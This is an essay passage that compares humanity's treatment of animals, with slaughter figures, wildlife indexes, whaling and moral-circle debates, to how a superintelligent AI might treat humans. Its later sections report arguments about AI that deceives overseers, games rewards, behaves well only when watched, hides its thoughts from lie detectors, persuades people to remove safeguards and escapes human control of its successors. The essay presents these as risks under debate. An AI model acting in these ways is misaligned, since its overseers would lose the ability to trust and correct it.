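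Governments report the number of animals killed for food to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) adds up these reports and gets 87.9 billion land animals for 2024, or nearly 11 per person. That was 1.85 percent more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. Chickens account for most of the total, and ducks, at 4.2 billion, outnumber pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Some countries report late or not at all. The total also leaves out fish, which governments record by weight. Nor does it include the male chicks that the egg industry kills, as Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year* points out.

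People breed chickens because they want something from them, whereas the voles in the meadow were just in the way, and the town would have been just as happy if they had never existed. Being useful protects honeybees, but people usually kill meat chickens at about six weeks old. The highway example therefore covers only part of how humans have treated other animals, and deliberate use involves a larger number of them.

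### What the Living Planet Index measures

The best-known figure for wildlife in recent decades comes from the Living Planet Index, which the Zoological Society of London runs with the conservation group WWF. According to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026*, the populations in the index declined by an average of 73 percent between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie (2026) explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* that this doesn't mean the world has lost 73 percent of its animals, or that 73 percent of species are in decline.

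A few collapses can pull the index's average down a long way because it uses a geometric mean. Suppose that one population of frogs falls from 100 to 5 while another grows from 100 to 146. The first is now 0.05 times its old size and the second 1.46 times. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.05 × 1.46, or 0.27, so the average decline is 73 percent, although the total number of frogs fell by only about a quarter, from 200 to 151.

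Something similar happens in the real data, although the actual calculation also gives some populations more weight than others. Of the 35,803 populations in the 2026 edition, 50 percent were declining, 43 percent were increasing and 7 percent were stable. The index covers only vertebrate populations that somebody has studied, so it leaves out insects. Changes between editions also show little about recent years. The headline decline went from 69 percent in 2022 to 73 percent in 2024 mainly because researchers had added and removed populations.

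The 1970 starting date also affects comparisons between regions. WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) put the decline at 95 percent in Latin America and the Caribbean but only 35 percent in Europe and Central Asia. Europeans had cleared most of their forests and killed off most of their large animals long before 1970, so the smaller figure is poor evidence that they treat wildlife better.

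The index is therefore good evidence that many wild populations have collapsed, but not that wildlife is disappearing everywhere. Extinctions are clearer evidence of wildlife loss. According to WWF, species are now dying out at least 100 times faster than they did before humans existed.

### Recoveries and protections

Mountain gorillas have done better than Russell's example might suggest. Surveyors counted about 250 in the Virunga mountains of central Africa in 1981 and 604 in 2015–16. Including those in Uganda's Bwindi forest, the total had passed 1,000 by 2018. The primatologist Martha Robbins and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of Virunga gorillas accustomed to human visitors, which guards followed every day and vets treated, had grown by about 4 percent a year over four decades, while the number of other gorillas there had declined slightly. Tourists help pay for this care,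 and a permit to spend an hour with gorillas in Rwanda costs $1,500. People protect these gorillas out of moral concern and also for the income they bring, which is a reason people protect bees too.

Whales are a clearer case because people gave up an industry for them. Industrial whalers killed nearly three million large whales in the twentieth century, and the total weight of wild marine mammals is about 70 percent lower than in 1850, according to *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (Nautilus, 2025). The International Whaling Commission's moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Norway, Iceland and Japan have hunted commercially since then, but on a far smaller scale. The number of humpbacks in the western South Atlantic fell from about 27,000 to about 450 by the 1950s, then recovered to nearly 25,000 by 2019.

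Large animals are returning on land too. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s Europe's wolves have increased by more than 1,800 percent and its beavers by more than 16,000 percent, and attribute this to greater tolerance. The percentages are large partly because so few of these animals were left. Pilcher (2026) reports in *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"* that the number of wild tigers has risen by more than 70 percent in 15 years.

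Optimists can make a good argument from these cases. Stone Age hunters may have killed nearly every large animal they could. People today could exterminate tigers in a few years, but instead they pay guards to protect them. Relative to the harm they could do, people now show far more restraint towards many wild animals, even though the total harm has also grown.

Governments have written some of that restraint into law. Protected areas covered 17.6 percent of the world's land and inland waters in 2024, although an earlier study had found that about a third of protected land was under intense human pressure. In 1822 Britain made it an offence to treat cattle cruelly, and the European Union banned barren battery cages for hens from 2012. But such laws tend to be weakest for the animals farmed in the largest numbers. The US Department of Agriculture does not apply the country's 1958 humane slaughter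 law to poultry.

### What people pay for a wildlife crossing

Road builders come closest to taking animals' wishes into account when they build bridges for wildlife. Washington State built one over Interstate 90 in the Cascade mountains, where elk, deer and other animals need to move between forests on either side. It cost about $6 million, roughly 0.6 percent of the budget of about $1 billion for widening and rebuilding 15 miles of the highway. The full share for animals was higher, because the project also includes more than 20 other crossings, though many of these are under bridges that had to be built over streams anyway.

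Crossings work well when fences guide animals to them. In Canada's Banff National Park, crossings and fences cut collisions between vehicles and wildlife by more than 80 percent. But drivers also benefit. In 2009 the road ecologist Marcel Huijser and colleagues put the average cost of hitting a deer at about $6,600, including vehicle repairs and injuries. At that cost, the bridge over Interstate 90 would pay for itself by preventing around 940 collisions, or fewer if some involved elk. People therefore spent some of the 0.6 percent on their own safety.

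A bridge over the 101 freeway near Los Angeles is better evidence of concern for animals. Its main purpose is to let an isolated population of mountain lions find mates, rather than to protect drivers, who seldom hit them. It has cost more than $90 million, including $25 million from the Annenberg Foundation. People will spend a lot of money on wild animals, at least on impressive ones that live near a rich city. But the freeway had already isolated the mountain lions for decades, and nobody proposed closing it.

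### What changed while brains stayed the same

Human biology, including the brain, has hardly changed since people hunted mammoths. Over that time, people's treatment of animals has become both much worse and, as with the protection of tigers, much better, so something other than biology must explain most of the change.

Whaling shows what the other causes might be. People had hunted whales for centuries, but they couldn't catch the fastest species until the explosive harpoon and the steam-powered catcher boat arrived in the nineteenth century. The new technology allowed a slaughter that earlier whalers would have carried out if they could. Petroleum and vegetable oils later replaced whale oil in lamps, soap and margarine, which made it much cheaper to stop whaling. Governments had set up the whaling commission in 1946 partly to keep the industry in business, but by 1982, when its members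 voted for the moratorium, most of them had little industry left to protect. Moral concern also mattered, since campaigners had spent a decade persuading the public that whales were worth saving. But they succeeded after stopping had become cheaper, and they needed an institution that could turn public feeling into a rule.

Human population growth also explains much of the harm to animals. There were about 600 million people in 1700, and there are more than eight billion now. Even if everyone had treated animals as their ancestors did, animals would still have lost a great deal of land.

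One could object that people did become more intelligent. Average IQ test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, though psychologists disagree about how far this reflects a real gain in reasoning. Hall also counts accumulated good ideas as a form of intelligence, and by that standard humanity is vastly smarter than it was. But the twentieth century brought both factory farming and most of the animal welfare laws now in force. If intelligence includes everything people have learned to do, it increased their ability both to harm animals and to protect them. Whether they harmed or protected animals depended largely on what the animals were worth to them.

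Something that hardly changes can't explain a change, but it might still have an effect. People have always needed oxygen, for example, but nobody would learn that by comparing centuries. Comparing individuals who live at the same time is a more useful way to test whether more intelligent people treat animals better.

### Clever children and vegetarian adults

The epidemiologist Catharine Gale and colleagues made such a comparison in 2007, using a study that follows people born in Britain in one week of 1970. Participants took intelligence tests at age 10 and answered questions about their diet at 30. Of the 8,170 with usable data, 366 (4.5 percent) said they were vegetarian.

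Participants who had higher IQ scores as children were more likely to be vegetarian as adults. Each extra 15 IQ points raised the odds by 38 percent, which would take a rate of 4.5 percent to about 6 percent. After Gale and colleagues adjusted for sex, social class and educational qualifications, the increase fell to 20 percent, which would take 4.5 percent to about 5.3 percent. These factors therefore explained some of the original difference. But adjusting for qualifications may remove too much, since intelligence could lead to vegetarianism partly by helping people get an education.

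The result gives optimists some support. The tests came 20 years before the diet, so becoming vegetarian can't have caused the high scores. But the study did not establish why people avoided meat, and some may have done so for their health rather than out of moral concern. A third of those who called themselves vegetarian also said they ate chicken or fish. The nine vegans, who avoid animal products most strictly, had scored about 10 points lower on average than the other vegetarians, but nine people are too few to support any conclusion.

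Even if the whole link is causal and reflects concern for animals, it is small. The great majority of clever Britons in the study ate meat, and a 15-point higher IQ was associated with only about one more vegetarian in every 60 people, before any adjustment. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2021, 39 percent of Indian adults described themselves as vegetarian, more than eight times the British share. Religion and custom account for that difference, which is too large to be explained by any plausible difference in intelligence.

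### Whether wealth does more than insight

McCluskey had the impression that rising wealth has slightly improved how people treat animals, but that rising intelligence has not. In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, he suggests that moral circles widen largely because people weigh costs and benefits, and only modestly because of principled altruism.

Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, gives an economic reason why wealth might make people more generous. Studies have found that well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being. On that assumption, giving up $100 reduces well-being about ten times as much for a person who earns $10,000 a year as for someone who earns $100,000. Since giving the same amount affects people less as they get richer,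 we would expect them to give more. Vallstrom cites an experiment in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But he also cites contrary evidence from games where one player decides how much to give another, in which the share that people give away falls as the sum gets larger.

The largest body of evidence on wealth and helpfulness comes from the psychologist Junhui Wu and colleagues, who combined 471 studies with more than 2.3 million participants from 60 societies. People of higher social class, measured by income, education or perceived rank, were slightly more likely to give, volunteer and cooperate, with a correlation of 0.065 (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*). If researchers split a population into halves by class and again by helpfulness, a correlation of this size would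 put about 52 percent of the higher-class half in the more helpful half, compared with about 48 percent of the lower-class half.

The details fit McCluskey's account better than the average does. The correlation between class and helping was 0.079 when helping took real time or money and 0.039 when people only stated an intention, as one would expect if wealth makes sacrifices easier. It was 0.065 when others could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not, which supports his suggestion, in *Further thoughts on AI ethics*, that people are kind partly to show others that they are cooperative. However, class in these studies includes education, so they don't cleanly separate wealth from insight. They are also mostly about helping other people, and most of them can't show that class causes the difference.

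Wealth also affects farmed animals in the opposite direction, because people buy more meat as they get richer. In China, the average supply of meat per person rose from less than 5 kilograms a year in 1961 to more than 60 in recent years. Lewis Bollard, who directed grants for farm animal welfare at the funder Open Philanthropy, observes that humanity can already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to. He also notes that the meat industry quickly adopted technologies that raised output, such as antibiotics and mechanised slaughter, but has largely avoided ones that would only reduce suffering, such as determining a chick's sex inside the egg so that hatcheries need not kill the males.

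McCluskey seems right that price matters more than understanding, but wealth doesn't always help animals. It helps those that people want alive, such as whales and tigers, when protecting them costs people little, and it harms those whose bodies people want to buy. Richer people can afford better conditions for chickens, but they also eat more chicken, and so far the increase in consumption has had a much larger effect.

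### Whether the moral circle keeps widening

Optimists often treat these episodes as a single trend. Laws against cruelty to cattle came after a long campaign against slavery, and later generations extended concern to other people and other animals. If reasoning drives this expansion, as Singer argues, a more intelligent mind should extend its concern further.

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that the expansion of the moral circle may be an illusion, because people notice the beings that have entered the circle and forget those that have left it. Ancient Greeks and Romans took great trouble over the wishes of their gods, but almost nobody now consults those gods before building something. People once gave far more weight to graves and the wishes of the dead. Fetuses have gained and lost protection repeatedly. Snakes were sacred in many places and are now treated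 as ordinary animals. Medieval courts tried rats and insects for damaging crops and sometimes acquitted them, while modern societies run factory farms.

A natural reply is that the gods left the circle because people stopped believing in them, not because people became less considerate. C. S. Lewis pointed out that someone who stops setting mousetraps because the mice have gone has not become kinder. Gwern quotes him because the same reasoning applies to apparent moral progress. People no longer burn witches mainly because they no longer believe in witches. The United States has not executed anyone for treason in decades, but Gwern suspects this is because no traitor could now put the country in serious danger. In the essay summarized in *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, he asks whether people have become more moral or only richer and safer.

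Factory farming is Gwern's best example, because it harms beings that certainly exist, and it developed in societies that were extending rights to people at the time. The forgotten gods are a weaker example. If the gods do not exist, no being suffered when people forgot them, so their loss is weak evidence about what happens to real creatures with interests. The animal trials are not good evidence of kindness, because courts that acquitted rats also hanged pigs. Gwern also mentions that the Nazis were great lovers of animals, and they did pass strict animal protection laws in 1933, so concern for one group can evidently grow while concern for another collapses.

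The image of a moral circle causes some of the confusion, because it suggests that a being is either in or out. *Beyond the Expanding Circle* points out that women, for example, usually had some moral standing, and that progress often meant giving more weight to people who were already inside. Most people would object to someone torturing a chicken for fun, so chickens are also inside their circle, but they give a chicken's interests less weight than a small saving on dinner. An optimist who predicts that AI will include humans in its moral circle therefore also has to say how much weight it will give their interests.

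Both sides can accept that moral concern has grown in some directions for long periods. Gwern's examples show that this growth isn't uniform, so it is unsafe to assume it will extend to new kinds of being, but they don't show that it is random. Slavery and cruelty to cattle lost their respectability after people argued against them, and the arguments probably made some difference, though they tended to succeed when the people who heard them could agree without great sacrifice.

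### What people expect of a more capable humanity

In March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, spent a week debating the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it’ll go well for animals". *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026) collects their reasons. The statement is useful here because it supposes that humans, or AI acting for them, become far more capable without any change in their values. The members who voted were volunteers from a community that worries about animals far more than most people do, so their votes don't show what the public thinks.

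Opinion was divided, and one participant saw a slight majority for "disagree", with votes clustered at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree". Many doubters cited the historical record. Adam Kruger first voted "slightly agree" because he expected AI to speed up the development of meat grown from cells. He changed his mind after reflecting that two centuries of technology had been very good for humans and arguably devastating for animals. Elif Özdemir wrote that, from the animals' point of view, humanity looks like an unaligned superintelligence, since growing ability has made it better at pursuing the same narrow goals.

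The more hopeful voters mostly expected treating animals well to require less sacrifice over time. Erich Grunewald agreed that technology had so far harmed animals more than better values had helped them. But he thought that meat from animals was nearing the limit of how cheap and tasty it could get, while substitutes had much more room to improve. He expected that acting on existing concern for animals would eventually require almost no sacrifice. Another voter argued that when abundance removes trade-offs, outcomes depend on what people ultimately value, and more people want animals to do well than want them to suffer.

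That argument is strongest for farmed animals, which suffer in the production of something people want. It is weaker for wild animals, which several voters thought mattered most because there are so many of them. Cheap substitutes for meat would free a lot of farmland, but they would not stop disease, hunger and predators from hurting wild animals. Some voters hoped that AI would eventually find ways to help. Others feared that people would take ecosystems to other planets and so multiply the suffering.

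A few voters did rely on insight. Tristan Katz thought an AI that reasoned from human values, removing their biases and inconsistencies, would probably care more about animals than people do. But he thought it about equally likely that an AI in charge would fix current human values in place, and he put the chance of a good outcome at 20 percent. Peter Wildeford, who ended up near the middle, suspected developers would train AGI mostly to imitate the values people held in 2025. The outcome for animals would then depend on how human morality developed afterwards.

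## Whether AI would stand to humans as humans stand to animals

The last steps of the animal argument assume that AI smarter than humans would stand to humans roughly as humans stand to animals. That assumption is safe only if whatever led humans to harm animals will also be present when AI deals with humans. Similarly, a drug that cures mice by blocking a certain protein will probably help people too, if they have the same protein and it plays the same part in their illness. Otherwise, a doctor can learn very little from the mice's recovery, however similar mice and people are in other ways.

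The cases of the meadow, the chickens and the whales suggest three causes of the harm. People wanted something, such as land, meat or oil, that was easiest to get by harming the animals. The animals had no power to stop them. And people cared too little about the animals to go without. Animals have often done better when one of these causes weakened. Many whale populations, for example, recovered after substitutes made whale oil less valuable and governments restricted hunting. So a difference between how AI would stand to humans and how humans stand to animals matters if it affects whether the AI's goals conflict with human interests, how much power humans have over the AI, or how much the AI cares about humans.

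### Where the two cases differ

The biggest difference between the two cases is that people make AI, whereas gorillas had no part in making humans. People choose the data and methods that go into an AI, test the result, and can throw it away if they dislike it. If gorillas had been able to breed humans for ten thousand generations, keeping only those who were good to gorillas, they would probably have a lot more forest today. This difference favours the optimist, because good design could remove both the conflict of goals and the lack of concern.

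It helps only to the extent that developers get the goals they aim for. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but their descendants invented contraception. A reader of *Are We Their Chimps?*, a hopeful LessWrong post from 2025, remarked that humans will be something like gods to a superintelligence, and that gods have had little success getting people to do what they want.

AI also learns from human writing, whereas early humans had no comparable record of what gorillas valued. According to *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a model trained on human text already has concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless", as traits of characters it can play, so developers can bring out a good character with a few dozen examples. That should make concern for humans much easier to produce in an AI than concern for gorillas was in humans. But the post argues that relying on this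 for a superintelligence is risky, because the theory that models play characters is an incomplete account of how they behave even now. Human writing also records how people treat the less capable, including the animals they eat. An AI that learned human values faithfully might treat people as people treat one another, or as people treat creatures they consider far beneath them.

People and AI can talk to each other, which removes Grace's main explanation of why humans don't trade with ants. Some optimists therefore prefer a comparison with human groups of unequal power. Firms, for example, usually hire low-paid workers instead of enslaving them. On this view, laws and property rights keep the peace more than kindness does, and AIs could live under the same laws. But slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and parents protect newborns who can't speak, so language is neither sufficient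 nor necessary for good treatment. It makes a bargain possible, but the stronger side still needs a reason to want one. Because people understand language, a persuasive AI might also talk them into removing a safeguard, a danger that gorillas don't face from humans.

An AI has no evolved appetite for meat or territory. In a passage that Hot Air reposted as *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014), Bostrom writes that even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but an AI need not care about any of them. This makes it unlikely that an AI would farm people for meat. It does much less to rule out an AI harming people as a side effect of its projects, as the highway builders harmed the voles in the meadow without wanting to eat them, because nearly any large project takes energy, land and computing power.

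The highway example may be too mild in one respect. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* points out that clean air, water and a stable climate could keep an AI from functioning optimally. People who keep the air clean for themselves also keep it clean for gorillas, but an AI would have no such selfish reason to look after the atmosphere because it doesn't breathe.

People tend to feel for creatures that resemble them, so the lack of a shared body or ancestry between humans and AI supports the pessimist. In 2019 the biologist Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed photographs of different organisms to about 3,500 people. The longer ago an organism's ancestors had split from those of humans, the less empathy and compassion people tended to report for it. An AI that had never had a face, a childhood or an injury could not come to pity humans through this kind of resemblance. Its concern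 would have to come from training, so this difference also makes the outcome depend on how well developers control what they build.

### Domination and natural selection

Humans may dominate other species because evolution made them competitive, with intelligence only making them good at it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry defends this view in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), where he writes that natural selection is a brutal contest that tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures. Humans and gorillas both evolved this way, but AI did not, so he sees no reason to expect it to want to subjugate anyone. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who holds that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

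Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AIs are going through natural selection too. A population evolves by natural selection if its members vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help them spread. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies copy whatever works best. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition among firms and armies to push people into handing over more and more decisions to AIs. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better. A human generation takes decades, but many generations of AI could pass in minutes, so these small advantages could add up quickly.

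Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how quickly this could happen. Suppose 1 percent of AIs follow the looser rule, and companies copy them 10 percent more often than the others in each generation. They would make up 54 percent of all AIs after 50 generations and more than 99 percent after 100.

Boudry accepts that AIs evolve in this broad sense, but thinks the outcome depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have. They are mostly friendly because people bred the friendly ones and put down those that attacked. Boudry considers an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since many choose their own mates, and today's AI is fully domesticated, since people decide which systems to build and release.

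He also denies that fierce competition between companies must lead to dangerous products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want to survive. He argues that even hostile governments have no use for an AI that might turn on them.

Domestication could change the outcome in this example. If developers catch and withdraw more than one in eleven of the looser AIs in every generation, those AIs lose their 10 percent advantage and die out. So both men could be right about the mechanism and still disagree about the result, which depends on how often people notice. Boudry weakens his own case on this point by quoting Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A breeder can see a dog bite, but a company that rewards good behaviour may also keep an AI that behaves well only when someone is watching.

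The example of air safety also covers only harm to a product's customers. Passengers choose safe airlines because they would be in the crash. But buyers of chicken have pushed producers towards cheaper meat for decades without doing much for the chickens. Competition is likely to produce AIs that are good to their customers, but it may do little to protect the people harmed when an AI quietly breaks the law for its owner.

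Boudry's objection works well against the fear that a clever machine will want to dominate people for its own sake. It is weaker against Sutskever's highway analogy, because people build highways to get from one city to another, with no wish to dominate the animals in the way. Boudry also doubts that advanced AIs need have goals of their own, and if he is right, they would have no equivalent of the highway to build. He does think a superintelligence bred in a truly Darwinian contest could become dangerous, and says that reading Hendrycks made him take this more seriously.

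### The case for a ruthless superintelligence

Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature, group or species is. He thought the pessimists needed a claim about likelihood, such as that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously unkind, which he found plausible. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a far stronger claim in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), that superintelligence will be callous and deceitful unless someone invents a way to prevent it. His argument does not rely on animals or natural selection.

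1. A superintelligence would do things that random actions would almost never achieve, such as founding new sciences, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either it imitates skilled people, or it searches for whatever actions will bring about the results it wants.
3. Imitation cannot take a machine far beyond what people already know.
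4. So a superintelligence will get its abilities mainly from searching for actions that bring about results.
5. A machine that works like this is ruthless by default, and nobody yet knows how to make it otherwise.

The last step draws on experience with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to repeat actions that earn a reward. Such programs often find loopholes. Byrnes thinks that a powerful one would turn "it's good if the human is happy" into a plan to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He does not think today's language models are like this, because they learned mostly by imitating people, who are rarely ruthless. In a follow-up, *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), he sets out objections to Yudkowsky and Soares and to people who focus on language models.

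Readers of the first post made several good replies. One was that people plan, learn from rewards and have built a civilisation, yet most of them are not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the human brain. He thinks something similar could probably work in AI and is trying to find it. His conclusion is therefore a prediction about what happens "by default", meaning if developers go ahead before anyone has solved this problem.

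Another reader argued that people became decent because others chose decent allies, and that the same pressure should work on AI. The reader said that faking affection for friends is hard to keep up, and that an AI's overseers could watch everything it did, run experiments on it and look inside it. Byrnes answered that keeping two stories straight is easy, since people do it whenever they discuss a television show's plot and then its actors. He said people find lying tiring mainly because most of them are not sociopaths, and that an AI trained with a lie detector would learn to hide its thoughts. Breeders have the same difficulty with traits they cannot see. Better tools for looking inside AIs would weaken his answer.

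A third reader thought it more than 50 percent likely that developers could keep an AI nice by continuing to train its character as it learned. Byrnes objected that an AI that invents one new field after another needs a way to test which ideas are worth keeping, and he expected training on that test to outweigh whatever the AI had picked up from people. The reader replied that people also interpret new experiences in light of values they already hold. The reader added that character training could remain a fixed share of the AI's training, though neither of them knows how large a share would be enough.

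The claim that only two routes to superintelligence exist looks like the weakest part of the argument. When someone asked for evidence, Byrnes said that if another approach plausibly led there, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That would be a reasonable guess in a settled field, but AI methods change quickly. Readers suggested, for example, that a model could think for a long time, keep its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes expects that mistakes would accumulate and make the model worse.

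He proposes a demanding test for anyone who thinks imitation is enough. Millions of language models would be sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they produced anything like human science and technology. AI models have solved some long-open mathematical problems since he wrote, but people chose the problems, so this falls short of his test. He has also said that it would count against his view, and he would "DEFINITELY feel confused", if a company trained an AI by reinforcement alone, without imitation, and it was not psychopathic.

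### Chimpanzees, mothers and babies

Elon Musk has used humans' treatment of other primates both to warn about AI and to reassure people about it. In a 2018 interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he warned that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed them into a very small habitat. By April 2023 he was planning an AI called TruthGPT and thought it would not want to destroy humanity. In an interview quoted by the news site ForkLog, he said that people could hunt down every chimpanzee but are glad that chimpanzees exist and try to protect their habitat. That July, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking".

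In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Elon Musk that humans are trying to understand the universe without expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have made protected zones for chimpanzees. "Even though humans could exterminate all chimpanzees, we've chosen ..." he said. Patel asked whether this was the best that humans could hope for. Musk replied that Grok, his company's AI, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make sure to tell it to. He added that humans are more interesting than rocks, and that wiping them out would yield only a tiny number of extra robots.

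Musk is right about the protected zones, but chimpanzees are endangered and their numbers are still falling. Human curiosity has sometimes harmed them too. American laboratories infected chimpanzees with hepatitis to study the disease, and the US National Institutes of Health gave up its last research chimpanzees only in 2015. Patel objected that humans may be less interesting than what an AI could turn them into. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), adds that an AI that wanted variety could build many different robots. He also doubts that people would enjoy lives an AI had arranged to be as interesting as possible to itself.

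*Are We Their Chimps?* argues that a sufficiently capable AI that has read widely would identify with humans, because it would recognise them as its precursors and share memories with them. It would also want to preserve itself, and since it would count humans as part of what it is, it would preserve them too. The post cites the primatologist Jane Goodall, who spent her life studying and defending chimpanzees, as an example of what a capable mind can do for a less capable one.

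A reader answered that Goodall's concern did not come from high intelligence, since top mathematicians don't consistently become conservationists. The author replied that people's limited attention forces them to choose what to care about, while a superintelligence could care about much more. That is true, but being able to care about more things does not give it a reason to do so. The reader added that most people would happily trade the welfare of chimpanzees for other things they want, so if the comparison holds, people should not want a superintelligence to take over. Identifying with a group does not guarantee kindness either, since people identify with one another far more than with chimpanzees and still fight wars.

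Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, offered a different comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that researchers try to give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would still care about people once it became more capable than them. He admitted that he did not know how. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with this approach and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

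Hinton's example shows that an agent can be devoted to a much less capable one. But maternal care evolved because babies carry their mothers' genes, not because mothers are clever, and even mice look after their young. An AI would have no such reason to care about people unless engineers supplied a substitute. Hinton's proposal, like the animal argument, therefore implies that intelligence alone is not enough. Byrnes is looking for the same kind of built-in concern.

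### What decides which animal humans would resemble

Writers on AI have compared humans with ants, chickens, gorillas, dogs and cats. The table shows how people treat each animal and what would have to be true of an AI for the comparison to fit.

| Animal | What people mostly want from it | How people treat it | When humans would be in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | Nothing | Ignore them unless they are in the way | The AI has no use for humans and no feelings about them |
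| Chickens | Meat and eggs | Breed and kill them by the billion | The AI needs something from humans that it can take by force, and cares little about them |
| Gorillas | That they go on existing, and some tourist income | Protect them in a small part of their former range | The AI values humans, but wants most of the land for other things |
| Dogs | Company, work and obedience | Feed them, and decide where they live and whether they breed | The AI likes having humans around and shapes them to suit itself |
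| Cats | Company and fewer mice | Feed them and let many of them roam | The AI likes having humans around and leaves them a good deal of freedom |

Humans are far more intelligent than all five animals, so the size of the gap can't explain why people keep dogs as pets but raise chickens in sheds. Treatment also doesn't improve steadily as the gap narrows. Gorillas are closer to humans than dogs are, but they have lost most of their land. Pigs seem to learn about as quickly as dogs, but people eat them. What people want from an animal explains much more, especially whether they want it alive and whether they want its habitat. This is somewhat reassuring, because even an enormous gap would not by itself settle how an AI treats people. But we also can't predict from an AI's great intelligence alone which animal in the table our treatment would resemble.

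For now, AI is like a domesticated dog in Boudry's sense, because people control its reproduction. They can use that control to influence the goals later AIs have regarding humans. If AIs come to design their own successors without supervision, they will be like feral dogs, and the goals they have by then will matter much more than any changes people still want to make.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), the information systems scholar Jean-Paul Van Belle tries to predict those goals by asking what moral principles a sentient superintelligence might hold. He explicitly does not assume that morality improves with intelligence. He lists eight principles and says how confident he is in each. He has high confidence that such an AI would prefer to err on the side of protecting beings that may be able to suffer, and that it would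 preserve other species in case they have qualities it cannot replace. He also expects it to judge people as individuals. But he is equally confident that it would put its own needs above those of less sentient beings, the reasoning people use to justify eating chickens. He has low confidence that greater sentience would make it more compassionate, or that humans could claim special treatment for having created it.

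Van Belle says that he has no empirical evidence for the list and that his confidence levels are subjective. One of the principles can be checked against human behaviour. He has high confidence that a superintelligence would treat weaker beings roughly as it hopes its own more powerful successors will treat it. People who expect superintelligence soon are already in a similar position, because they have power over animals and expect something more powerful than themselves. Some of them worry deeply about animals, but the prospect of a stronger species has not ended intensive chicken farming. The principle also gives an AI a selfish reason to be kind only if it believes that its conduct will influence its successors.

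### Whether being a pet would be cooperation

One reader of Byrnes's post gave humanity about a one-in-six chance of avoiding doom if anyone builds superintelligence, and in nearly all of those cases people would live as house pets. The reader observed that dogs have almost no control over their relationship with humans, and that the AI would likewise decide whether to keep people.

Such an arrangement could still be cooperation, as long as both sides did better than they would have without it. A stray dog that finds a good home gets food, warmth and medical care, and its owner gets company. This counts as cooperation even if the dog never agreed to it. But people left alone are much better off than a stray. They already have cities, friendships, careers and elections, and a keeper would have to offer them something better. A superintelligence that cured most diseases might do that for some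 people. For others, losing any say in the future would outweigh the cures, so the arrangement would not be cooperation for them.

Even a happy pet depends on its owner's goodwill. American shelters still kill hundreds of thousands of dogs a year, many of them healthy but unwanted. A dog has few ways to punish an owner who abandons it, and most of its protection comes from laws that other humans made. People kept as pets by an AI would need either an owner whose concern for them was very stable or some power of their own, such as a reliable way to leave.

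Owners can also change what their pets are like. Buyers like pugs with flat faces, so breeders have made the faces so flat that many pugs struggle to breathe. Boudry recalls a cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* that was bred to want to be eaten and recommends cuts of itself to the diners. He uses it to suggest how willingly an AI should accept being switched off. A superintelligence that kept humans could change them through breeding too, and after enough generations they might be delighted with whatever it wanted from them. They would then be doing very well by their own standards, so anyone deciding today whether to accept such a future should judge it by the interests people have now.

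## Whether a little concern would be enough to spare humans

Anyone who feeds and houses a dog for twelve years has to care about it a good deal. Some optimists think humans could survive under a superintelligence that cared about them far less than that. They argue that it would have so many resources that leaving Earth alone would mean giving up almost none of them. They point out that humans set aside land for wildlife and build bridges for elk, which takes a much larger share of what humans own.

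1. A superintelligence will have at least some small concern for humans.
2. Sparing humans would cost it only a tiny share of its resources.
3. Nothing else it wants will weigh against sparing them.
4. So it will spare them.

This requires much less of an AI than the argument from moral insight does. An AI that cared almost entirely about paperclips, and a billionth as much about people, might meet the requirement.

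### The price of sunlight

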